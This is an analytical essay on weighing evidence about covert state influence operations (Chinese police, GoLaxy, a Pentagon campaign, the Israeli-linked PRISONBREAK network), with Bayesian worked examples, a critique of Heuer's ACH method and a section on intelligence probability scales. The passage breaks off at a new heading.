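OpenAI searched the open internet for traces of this activity. The best match was a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". According to the user's report, the operation had launched it against Takaichi. Investigators found small numbers of posts with the hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025, and many of the accounts that used it dated from the same weeks. The match is better evidence that the user had inside knowledge because the hashtag's audience was tiny. The campaign's most-watched YouTube video had four views, so hardly any outsider could have known about the hashtag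 and claimed credit for it.

Two other matches are weaker, because an outsider could have read about them. The user described a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The logo of revealscum.com contains the same phrase, but OpenAI had exposed that site in May 2024 and linked it to Spamouflage, the network Meta had tied to Chinese law enforcement. The user also said that operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. Voice of America had reported on such posts in October 2023. OpenAI found that an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" had posted an obituary in August 2023, but did not attribute the account to a specific operation.

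Together, the matches make it very unlikely that the user invented the operations. But none of them shows whether the headcount is accurate, and OpenAI said it could not prove or disprove all the user's claims. It also could not check reports that operators posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident and forged documents from an American county court. Evidence of such acts would come from the victims or the platforms' records.

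The figure of 300 operators may include police officers who post occasionally. In one update, the user wrote that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. If all 300 operators had shared that work equally, each would have made about 167 posts, or roughly three weeks' work at ten posts a day. So unless the update covers a short period or a smaller unit, most operators were probably not working full-time on Western platforms.

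It would be a bigger mistake to multiply 300 by the 31 provincial-level governments of mainland China and conclude that 9,300 people are involved, because the user's province might be unusually large or its government unusually keen. OpenAI's figure, "at least hundreds", requires only that the user's number be roughly right. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) also handled this well by presenting the "large-scale" effort as OpenAI's interpretation of the evidence.

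An operator's reports to a superior are good evidence of intent, because the superior set the goals and the operator gains nothing by misdescribing them. The operator does have a reason to exaggerate the results, which the superior may be unable to check. For example, the operators of "Dark Clark" took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

Suppose 30% of operations succeed, and operators report success after 95% of the successes and 70% of the failures. A report of success then raises the probability that the operation worked from 30% to only 37%. A report of failure lowers it to 7%, because few operators would admit to a failure that hadn't happened. The user's less flattering figures therefore deserve more weight. Fewer than 150 of the 50,000 posts (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments, and some of those may have come from the operation's own accounts. The user also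 reported that platforms had removed almost 200 accounts in the first few days of the Takaichi campaign. The surviving posts therefore understate how much the operators published, but the removals also suggest that many posts didn't last long.

View counts are a poor measure of harassment, which can succeed even if only the target sees it. The user claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted his account but could not confirm that the complaints were the reason.

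There is about a 95% chance that the user was describing real influence work by Chinese police, and perhaps an 85% chance that it involved hundreds of people. The chance that most provinces have teams as large as the one described is closer to even.

### GoLaxy's leaked papers

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of Chinese documents. They appeared to come from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that monitors public opinion for Chinese companies and government bodies. The university later released them as Goldstein and Brett Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents* so that others could examine them. Goldstein and Benson, a Vanderbilt colleague, had first described the documents that August in an essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reprinted. The essay said GoLaxy was "already undertaking such operations", meaning subtle persuasion with AI-generated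 content. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), a news report on the same documents, was more cautious.

The Times reported that an employee upset about wages and working conditions seems to have leaked the GoLaxy papers. That is a common motive for a real leak, but it would also make a good cover story for a forgery. Former US officials told the newspaper that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's partnerships with Chinese intelligence and internal security agencies. This supports the papers on one important point, although readers can't check it. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) reports that researchers also found inauthentic accounts identified in the papers. A forger could have copied a list of existing spam accounts, but would have had little reason to include the papers' complaints about limited funding.

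The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that GoLaxy removed a whole section on government relationships from its website after the Times asked for comment. This suggests that the company had advertised its government work. It is only weak evidence about whether the company ran fake accounts, because an innocent company might also delete such pages for fear of sanctions. The papers themselves are about 95% likely to be genuine.

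A genuine document can contain false claims made to win business. GoLaxy wrote that its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, could follow political events, create high-quality content and carry out "rapid counterattacks", and that it had "already produced certain political effects". A firm looking for government money would write this whether or not the system worked. The papers also acknowledge trouble creating fake personas on Facebook, which is more credible because it would put customers off.

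Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before DeepSeek's models became widely known in early 2025. The Record reports that GoLaxy uses DeepSeek to animate its personas, but the Times took its information about DeepSeek from GoLaxy's website, where it referred to the company's public platform. Combining an old plan for personas with a new announcement about a chatbot can suggest a working system that neither source establishes.

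A second leak shows that a firm's plans can far exceed its means. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) examines files from Geedge Networks, which sells censorship and monitoring equipment. The firm's researchers wanted to use language models to predict which citizens would cause trouble. The 2024 files describe a shortage of advanced chips, and the researchers then moved towards simpler methods.

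The Times could not tell from the papers whether GoLaxy had used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. Ohlberg reports that the accounts in the files were at an early stage of development, and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing. According to the papers, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policies. During the dispute over Hong Kong's 2020 security law, it also identified some 180,000 Twitter accounts and pushed out messages that played down opposition to the law. In December 2023 it recommended messages that, in the Times' words, "the company or others" could use before Taiwan's election, but this is not evidence that anyone sent them.

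The papers establish that GoLaxy was interested in people in the United States, and perhaps that it collected data about them. GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. The Record suggests GoLaxy's personas were "possibly" at work in the country, but former officials told the Times that they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy influence operation there.

GoLaxy called the Times' information "misinformation". It denied building a bot network, doing any work related to elections, or being affiliated with any government agency. The last denial is hard to believe. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, founded GoLaxy, and the company's chairman is deputy director of one of the academy's institutes. Ohlberg adds that GoLaxy had publicly listed security and military bodies among its clients. However, Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation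 that the government directly controls the firm, and former officials told the Times that the government may not direct its daily work. The company's other denials are little evidence either way.

The Record reports that GoLaxy had nearly 1,000 employees, but many of them presumably worked on ordinary monitoring for domestic clients, so the total probably overstates the size of any covert foreign operation. Ohlberg argues that GoLaxy is one of many competing firms that sell monitoring and comment-management tools to Chinese courts, hospitals, universities and police. The existence of so many firms makes it more likely that somebody in China is doing such work abroad, but less likely that GoLaxy's files describe a single national plan. Ohlberg also cites, without vouching for it, an allegation by X's head of product that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on the platform. Without a published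 method, such a figure is weak evidence of scale.

GoLaxy is about 90% likely to have worked for Chinese security or intelligence bodies and perhaps 80% likely to have run fake accounts aimed at people outside mainland China, but only about 25% likely to have been routinely running generative AI personas against foreign audiences by 2025. The essay's phrase "already undertaking" implies that this last claim is established.

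### The Pentagon's campaign and its wish list

A Reuters investigation, published in full by TimesLIVE as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), found that the US military had used fake accounts to impersonate Filipinos, starting in 2020. The accounts disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. Reuters spoke to more than two dozen people, including officials and contractors, and found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions. A related campaign told Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that Chinese vaccines might contain pork. According to an internal X document, the company used IP addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 accounts to US Central Command and its contractors in Tampa, Florida.

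A senior defence official also acknowledged the secret propaganda but gave no details. The insiders, the account data and an admission against the Pentagon's own interest make the evidence of a covert state campaign much stronger here than anything public about GoLaxy. However, Reuters did not report that the campaign used AI, and could not establish how many people saw the posts. The Philippine president threatened in June 2021 to jail people who refused vaccines, but many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a controversy over a dengue vaccine.

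In February 2024 the Pentagon awarded General Dynamics IT, the main contractor on the vaccine campaign, $493 million to continue providing clandestine influence services. A contract price is better evidence of scale than an operator's boast, because the buyer has agreed to pay it. But this contract covers many kinds of services, so its price isn't the cost of the vaccine campaign and doesn't show how much of the money goes to fake accounts.

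The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) described a list of technology that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The command wanted AI agents that could monitor online discussion, reply to posts and "suppress dissenting arguments". It also wanted access to the profiles and networks of people who tried to discredit its messages, to target them more precisely.

The list resembles GoLaxy's brochure, but it comes from a buyer, and buyers usually ask for what they lack, whereas sellers exaggerate what they have. The list is therefore strong evidence of interest and slight evidence that the command did not yet have the full system. The command's spokesman said its AI capabilities were "developed and employed" under rules that require human oversight, and that its operations did not target Americans. "Employed" may mean that some AI tools are in use, or it may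 be standard wording.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America*, makes a claim of use. He reports that the Pentagon runs La Tilde, a site that mixes personal finance guides with articles praising US military efforts in the region. Such a site can serve a covert operation even if it names its sponsor. According to Lawfare, fake personas in the pro-Western network exposed in 2022 shared links to sites whose footers named US Central Command as their sponsor.

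Some personas in that military-linked network had AI-generated faces, so an American military operation has very likely used AI covertly in this limited sense. But a face generator is far simpler than the autonomous agents on the wish list, so evidence of its use should hardly change a reader's view of whether the military uses such agents. The same applies to a Chinese network that uses AI for its logos.

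### What it means when nobody finds anything

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a state runs some programme, and a 60% chance that the programme would have surfaced by now if it existed. Of 100 such claims, 50 would be true, and 30 of those programmes would have surfaced. If nothing has surfaced, the claim must be one of the other 20 true ones or the 50 false ones. The probability that it is true is therefore 20 out of 70, or about 29%.

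Assuming that no evidence turns up for a programme that doesn't exist, the rule in odds is:

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − chance that a real programme would have surfaced)

| Chance that a real programme would have surfaced | Probability after silence, from 50% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 49% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |

The chance in the left-hand column is hard to estimate. The Philippine campaign began in spring 2020, but its anti-vaccine side became public only in June 2024. Facebook identified military accounts by the summer of 2020 and complained privately to the Pentagon. A reader who saw no takedown report that year would have been wrong to infer that the platforms had found nothing. If a secret programme has a 15% chance of surfacing each year, the chance that it surfaces within four years is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. Four years of silence would lower a 50% probability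 that the programme exists to 34%, while one year would lower it only to 46%.

Democracies leave records that can eventually become public. The Pentagon's inspector general evaluated US Africa Command's influence operations in July 2025 and released a redacted version of the evaluation in February 2026 under the freedom of information law (DoD OIG 2025). China's military and intelligence units rarely publish details of what they buy, as Ohlberg notes, so a lack of procurement records from them is very weak evidence that no programme exists. Missing records would be stronger evidence in the case of a Chinese city government, which often publishes its contracts.

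A lack of reports is also weak evidence that no operation exists if few people are looking, for example because the targets speak a language that few researchers read. It is stronger evidence if someone with good access has searched specifically for the operation. American spy agencies monitored GoLaxy for signs of operations in the US, and former officials say they saw none. If the prior probability of such an operation was 20%, and the agencies had a 50% chance of noticing one and telling the former officials, the probability should fall to about 11%.

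The fact that no programme has surfaced counts most heavily against a large one, because a large programme has more accounts, staff and contractors who might expose it. Suppose a reader gives a 40% probability to no programme, 40% to a small one and 20% to a large one. If a small programme has a 20% chance of surfacing and a large one an 80% chance, then after none surfaces the probabilities become 53% for no programme, 42% for a small one and 5% for a large one. The reader should still take a small programme seriously but consider a large one unlikely.

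Silence can't make a large programme more likely, even if the state is good at hiding one. Good concealment reduces the chance of exposure, so silence counts for less against the programme, but at most it leaves the probability where it started. In the first example, 30 cases in 100 end in exposure, after which the reader is certain, and 70 end in silence, after which the reader is 29% confident. Weighted by how often each occurs, these average 50%, the starting figure. If exposure would make a reader more confident, silence has to make the reader less confident, at least slightly. Someone who treats both as confirmation can't test the belief by searching for evidence.

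Secrecy can explain a lack of evidence about who ordered an operation much more easily than a lack of posts. A state can hide its contracts and orders, but an operation that sways millions of people has to show them something, and some of those people will keep copies. Before accepting that a programme is well hidden, a reader can ask the person making the claim what finding would lower their confidence. For GoLaxy, one such finding would be that researchers followed the accounts in its files for a year and no account tried to influence anyone abroad.

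## Weighing rival explanations against each other

A likelihood ratio always compares explanations, so a reader can't weigh evidence that "state X did it" without deciding what else might have happened. Six alternatives come up so often that they are worth checking for every claim:

| Explanation | What investigators would expect to find | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor selling to the state | Office hours, paid staff, perhaps work for unrelated clients | Proof that officials typed the posts themselves |
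| A patriotic volunteer | Irregular hours, little money, views that survive a change in the government's line | A payroll, or output in many languages |
| A profit-seeking content farm | Adverts or sales links, subjects that follow the traffic | Expensive content that earns nothing |
| A domestic political actor | Attacks on one party's local rivals, bills paid inside the country | No interest in who wins locally |
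| Another state posing as X | Clues to X that are cheap to plant and easy to find | Clues that only X's own money or staff could leave |
| Uncoordinated real users | Long, varied account histories and different wording | Shared registration details, identical posts |

The explanation that a contractor ran the accounts contradicts some claims about a state but not others. If a firm ran them for a ministry, the claim that ministry staff did it is false, but the claim that the state is responsible is true. If the firm's client was a mining company, both claims are false. The list of explanations should therefore separate contractors with a state client from those without one. The explanations should also be mutually exclusive, because otherwise their probabilities may not add up to 100%.

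Leaving an explanation off the list amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Suppose a reader considers only states X and Y, thinks them equally probable, and then finds evidence that is four times as probable if X is responsible as if Y is. The probability that X is responsible is then 80%. Now suppose the reader adds a private firm that was just as probable at the start and just as likely as X to leave that evidence. The odds for X, Y and the firm become 4 to 1 to 4, and the probability for X falls to 44% on the same evidence.

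### Heuer's eight steps

The best-known method for comparing explanations comes from Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst who set it out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes how most analysts work: they pick the answer that seems likeliest and check whether the evidence fits it. It usually does, because most evidence fits several answers. Heuer's method, known as ACH, makes analysts compare the answers on paper:

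1. List the hypotheses, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds. Keep any that merely lack evidence until something contradicts them.
2. List the evidence for and against each, including assumptions and things that ought to be there but aren't.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
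4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and delete items that don't help to tell them apart.
5. Read down the columns and try to reject hypotheses. The one with the fewest inconsistent items is probably the likeliest.
6. Find the few items that drive the result, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the winner.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

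The third step in Heuer's method, judging how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between the explanations, matters most. He compares weak evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not with what. Content that flatters a government is similarly weak evidence of who made it.

His advice to keep unproven hypotheses applies especially to deception, since a good deception leaves few traces. A false flag should therefore stay on the list, with its starting probability unchanged.

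The fifth step is the weakest. Later versions of ACH score each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative scores. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five items of evidence. Hypothesis A scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while B scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B ranks higher because its total is −1 and A's is −2, although four of the five items are highly consistent with A. If the scores from −2 to 2 meant that an item had a 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% probability under a hypothesis, multiplying those probabilities would make the evidence about five times as probable under A as under B.

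The totals also depend on how freely an analyst uses −2. Suppose two analysts agree that five items mildly contradict A and three items contradict B more strongly. One gives each of those three items −2, so A wins with −5 against B's −6. The other saves −2 for evidence that would be nearly impossible if the explanation were true and gives the three items −1 each, so B wins with −3 against A's −5. Heuer wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," and called the count a rough ranking.

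### How the method did in experiments

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half took a half-day course in the method and then had to use it. The other half worked as they liked and took the course afterwards. Everyone was given the same invented case and estimated the probability that a captured man belonged to each of four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and the frequency in each tribe of 12 features, such as speaking a certain language. If the features are independent, the correct probabilities are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

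The ACH group's probabilities were wrong by 26 percentage points on average and the other group's by 21. Random numbers would have been wrong by 33. Both groups still did poorly, since an analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have been wrong by only 13. With 25 people in each group, the 5-point gap between them could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the method helped. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other.

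Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, went through the same analysts' written work:

| What the analysts did | ACH group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
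| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The ACH group were better at spotting useful evidence, but their probabilities were no more accurate. One likely reason is that the method doesn't use prior probabilities, which mattered here. Another is that people don't follow the method. Only 5 of the 25 counted just the inconsistent evidence, as the course had taught them.

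Other experiments have had similar results, though some are weak evidence. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), a study of 24 people, found that ACH reduced the tendency to favour a first guess only among those without experience of analysis. Martha Whitesmith tested the version that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches, using a scenario based on the Iraq weapons case. She found that it reduced neither this bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived. Her experiment had fewer than 50 participants and only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so its result is only about 1.7 times as probable if the method does nothing as if it helps moderately.

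Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used more realistic evidence, which was expressed in words such as "likely" and came from informants with Admiralty ratings. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases of graffiti, each the work of either a gang member or a street artist. The group using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) gave probabilities that were no more consistent than the other group's. ACH users also tended to count evidence that favoured neither explanation as support for one of them.

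### What defenders say, and what is left

Defenders of the method reply that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages and a complete list of suspects. Mandel and colleagues accept that their task was artificial, but see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a murkier one. That answer is only partly convincing, because a matrix might be most useful when there are hundreds of reports to keep track of, and the experiment had 12 items on one page.

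The ACH group also ranked the hypotheses hardly better than the other group did, which weakens another defence of ACH, that it is meant to rank hypotheses rather than produce probabilities. In a 2017 review of such techniques, Coulthart concluded that ACH was effective and had a "highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues call that conclusion unwarranted because the earlier studies were small, often lacked a proper comparison group and gave mixed results.

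Heuer also argued that the matrix helps a team see exactly where its members disagree. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In one study, nine three-person student groups used a shared version of ACH, and the bias persisted in all of them. It was weaker in groups whose members began with different beliefs, which suggests that who is on the team may matter more than the matrix.

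Of the 25 analysts without training, 14 drew a similar matrix on their own, so the results are stronger evidence against ACH's scoring rule than against writing the evidence out in a grid. The grid's layout may also matter. In a test with 161 people at a British university, participants were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the hypotheses ran down the side and the evidence across the top, the reverse of Heuer's design.

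The parts of ACH worth keeping are asking how each item of evidence fits every explanation, checking which items most affect the result, and keeping a written record so that others can find mistakes. The counting rule should be dropped. It is unclear whether ACH helps people think of more explanations. The 50 analysts were given the list of tribes, and in a study of 27 junior engineers, ACH users did not consistently come up with more hypotheses than people using other techniques. A standard list of rival explanations is an easy safeguard, though nobody seems to have tested it for influence operations.

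### Probabilities, rescaling and averages

Heuer mentions an optional refinement that is better than his main method. For each cell of the matrix, the analyst estimates how probable the item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. To find the probability of each hypothesis, the analyst multiplies its prior by the numbers in its column, then divides the result by the total for all the hypotheses. This is Bayes' rule applied to several explanations at once.

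People need some help to weigh rival explanations well. Mandel found that when analysts judged the probability of two opposite hypotheses and then had to pick one, only 53% consistently picked the one they had called more probable. After brief training that had them count imaginary cases, 83% did. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of probability training improved forecasters' accuracy scores by 6 to 11% in tournaments held over four years.

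Some errors in probability estimates can be corrected afterwards. If an analyst gives four rival explanations 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so at least one figure is too high. Taking 5 points off each restores the total to 100%. When Mandel and colleagues rescaled their analysts' answers on this principle, the average error fell from 23 points to 15. Dividing each answer by the analyst's total reduced it to 13.

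Averaging different people's answers helps further, because some of their errors cancel. If the right answer is 60% and two analysts say 40% and 85%, they are wrong by 20 and 25 points, but their average is wrong by 2.5. If they say 75% and 85%, both are too high, and their average is wrong by 20 points, the same as the typical analyst. Averaging the rescaled answers of all 50 analysts cut the error to 9 points, 61% below the original figure. Most of the gain came from the first three people.

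Part of this gain comes from the method rather than the analysts' judgment. Rescaling and averaging random numbers also reduces the error a lot, because the result drifts towards 25% for each tribe, which was already a fairly good answer here. But the analysts' average had an error of 9 points, compared with 13 for that flat guess. Its ranking of the tribes also improved as more people were added, which did not happen with random numbers. The test used only one problem, so the size of the gain may not carry over to others.

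Some evidence for combining judgments comes from real intelligence work. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that forecasts from a classified US prediction market, where analysts see and respond to a combined forecast, were substantially more accurate than forecasts on the same questions made in the ordinary way. Mandel (2019) was "somewhat skeptical" of that comparison and of the idea that the wisdom of the crowd explained the market's better accuracy, although he favours combining judgments. Averaging works best if people write down their estimates before they talk, since otherwise they tend to share the same mistakes.

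### When several clues are really one

Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 27, which would raise a 20% probability to 87%. If all three come from the same source, as when several newspapers quote one official, the combined ratio is little more than 3 and the probability rises only to about 43%.

Suppose that 90 of 100 state-run networks have a salaried office team, and so do 30 of 100 networks run by others. Office teams post in working hours, use desktop computers and go quiet at weekends, so each of these habits is three times as common among the state-run networks. But seeing all three still leaves 90 networks against 30, because the habits all come from having an office. In practice, a single habit may be a coincidence, so the other two add a little evidence that there is an office. Even proof of an office, though, would favour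 a state operator by only three to one.

A good test is to imagine that the claim is false and the first clue has already turned up. If the second clue would then be no surprise, its ratio should be close to 1. For example, if the first clue has a ratio of 3, the second 1.2 once the first is known, and the third 1.1 once both are known, the combined ratio is 3 × 1.2 × 1.1, or about 4.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) gives no guidance on clues that overlap, and it may encourage analysts to count them twice because its matrix gives each clue its own row. When Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin gave ACH users two clues that always occurred together, the users tended to score them as separate evidence. They did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see.

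### PRISONBREAK

In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), most of them at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, applied ACH to an influence operation and published their matrix, which is rare. They described a network of 53 X accounts, which they called PRISONBREAK, that posed as ordinary Iranians and urged people to overthrow their government.

The key episode took place on 23 June 2025, during Israel's 12-day war with Iran. Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison, which holds many political prisoners, between 11:17am and 12:18pm, according to Human Rights Watch. At 11:52 one of the accounts mentioned an explosion there. At 12:05 another posted an AI-generated video of the prison's entrance blowing up, a minute before the first apparently genuine footage that the researchers found on X. News outlets republished the AI-generated video as real before BBC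 Persian called it fabricated. Soon after the strikes ended, accounts in the network told people in Tehran that the area was safe and that they should go and free the prisoners. One post with an edited video got 46,000 views.

The account evidence helps test whether these were unconnected real users. About half of the accounts appear to have registered with the same unusual email domain, although X hides most of its letters. The network made only 0.5% of its posts before 2025, although all but one of the accounts dated from 2023. Linvill's team first noticed 37 accounts with similar posting hours, software, types of profile picture and long periods of inactivity. Those similarities are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team grouped the accounts by them. The email domain is a better test because it was not one of the similarities used to group the accounts.

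A content farm is unlikely, since the network seems to have spent money on fake engagement and sold nothing. An exile group that wanted the Iranian government to fall is harder to dismiss. It would also write good Persian, call for an uprising and perhaps welcome Israel's help, and it could hire professionals without a state behind it.

Citizen Lab's matrix compares three explanations, all of them governments:

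| Evidence | Israel | United States | Another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge of Israeli strikes | Fits | Unclear | Conflicts |
| Posts timed to match the strikes | Fits | Unclear | Conflicts |
| Skilled use of AI video | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Consistent use of Persian | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Calls for an uprising | Fits | Fits | Unclear |
| Coordination with a pro-Israel account | Fits | Unclear | Conflicts |
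| Activity began the day before Donald Trump's inauguration | Fits | Unclear | Unclear |
| Middle Eastern working hours | Fits | Unclear | Fits, for some states |
| Resembles campaigns attributed to Israel | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Israel's foreign minister reposted the video | Fits | Unclear | Conflicts |

The researchers concluded that an Israeli agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network. They gave American involvement a "medium-high" likelihood and another state's involvement a low one. But they could not conclusively attribute the operation, mainly because outsiders can't see X's account data.

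The conclusion is sensible, but the matrix has several of the faults that the experiments found in ACH. Skilled AI video and good Persian fit all three governments, so Heuer's fourth step would delete them. The researchers inferred advance knowledge of the strikes from the timing of the posts, so the first two rows count the same evidence twice. The resemblance to other Israeli campaigns belongs in the prior. IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims* also supports that prior, since it mentions a separate Israeli-linked project that the newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker exposed.

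The United States column has only one conflict, which may explain its "medium-high" rating, but six of its cells are marked unclear. If four of those items were independent, and each were twice as likely if Israel was responsible as if the United States was, they would favour Israel by 16 to 1. The text even describes three of the six (the working hours, the pro-Israel account and the minister's repost) as inconsistent with American responsibility. Ratings of "high" and "medium-high" for two rival explanations are also hard to turn into probabilities that add up to 100%, unless the two governments worked together.

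The next table adds a private group with no state client and merges overlapping rows. All the numbers are illustrative. Those below the first row are guesses at how probable each item would be under each explanation.

| | Israel or its contractor | US or its contractor | Another state | Private group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 35% | 20% | 10% | 35% |
| Fake video during the strikes, with follow-up | 40% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
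| Coordination with a pro-Israel account | 40% | 20% | 5% | 30% |
| Posts follow a working day in Israel's time zone | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Foreign minister reposts the video | 15% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Result** | **91%** | **3%** | **under 1%** | **6%** |

For Israel, the product is 0.35 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.00672. Dividing this by the total for all four columns, 0.00739, gives 91%.

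The working hours get a guessed ratio of only 2 because they also roughly match a working day in Tehran, when anyone addressing Iranians might post. The link to the pro-Israel account hardly helps distinguish an Israeli operation from one run by a friendly exile group. Citizen Lab had only medium confidence in that link, and based it partly on 70 apparently paid accounts that promoted both the account and the operation. The minister's repost is weak evidence because news outlets also took the video for real, and a minister defending the strike would gladly have shared it whoever made it.

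Two of the numbers are especially open to dispute. One is the 10% chance that a private group would have posted such a video so quickly. The video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and someone with a photograph of the gate and an AI video generator might not have needed advance warning of the strike. Citizen Lab concedes that a professional group could conceivably have done it. The other is the starting probability, since exile groups may run far more such networks than anyone has exposed.

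| Change to the numbers | Israel or its contractor | Private group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 6% |
| Private group has a 30% chance of posting the video so fast, not 10% | 82% | 15% |
| Starting probabilities of 15% for Israel and 55% for a private group | 76% | 17% |
| Both changes | 56% | 39% |

Israel remains the most likely explanation in every row, but in the last it is only slightly more likely than not. Leaving out the minister's repost lowers the first result only from 91% to 87%, so the repost is hardly worth arguing about. About 80% seems a fair estimate of the probability that Israel or its contractor was responsible. The evidence can't show whether it was an agency or a contractor. Citizen Lab mentions Team Jorge and Archimedes Group, two Israeli companies that sold covert campaigns around the world and advertised ties to Israeli intelligence, but neither has a known link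 to this network.

Outsiders could check from public posts which days the network is quietest and how active it is on Jewish holidays. Both would help to distinguish Israeli from American operators, since Israelis mostly rest on Friday and Saturday and Americans on Saturday and Sunday. The identity of the email domain's owner would be better evidence, and X's login records might establish which country the operators worked from. Citizen Lab sent X the list of accounts on 30 September 2025 and had received no reply when it published.

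## Saying how sure one is

Citizen Lab rated the likelihood of Israeli responsibility for PRISONBREAK "high" and of American involvement "medium-high", leaving readers to guess what odds those words meant. Anyone who judges a claim 80% likely faces the same problem when reporting it. Intelligence services have struggled with it since the early 1950s, and researchers have tested some of their solutions.

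### From Kent's odds to official scales

In March 1951 the CIA's estimates office warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-bloc neighbours was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped to run the office, had meant a chance of about 65%. A State Department official told Kent that he had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

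Kent (1964) argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* for using a few standard phrases with fixed odds. He opens with a briefing on reconnaissance photographs. The officer reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, says it is "almost certainly" military, and adds that it is "possible" the country will turn it into a strategic base. The runway can be measured, but the other two statements are judgments, and "possible" gives the listener almost no idea of the odds. Kent wanted "probable" to mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" to mean 93%, give or take about 6.

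Most of his colleagues went on using the words without the numbers. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was keener on numbers, and in January 1976 it began an experiment that Marchio (2014) describes in *If the Weatherman Can*. Analysts gave a percentage for the probability of a judgment and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. Only 128 of the 750 readers the DIA surveyed replied, so the result may overstate how many cared. Most of those who replied liked the percentages, but few saw much use in the letters. The DIA dropped the letters and kept the percentages, probably until about 1979.

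The errors about Iraq's weapons revived concern about how intelligence analysts express uncertainty. Congress told US agencies in 2004 to do this properly, and since 2015 ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203) has attached a numerical range to each phrase for likelihood. British analysts use a similar scale called the probability yardstick.

| US phrases | US range | UK phrase | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
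| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely; probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

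ODNI urges analysts to use only one set of phrases, either the one starting with "almost no chance" or the one starting with "remote". Otherwise readers may look for a difference between "likely" and "probable" where there isn't one. The American and British scales mostly agree, but "realistic possibility" on the British scale means slightly less likely than not, which few people would guess without the table.

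### How readers understand the words

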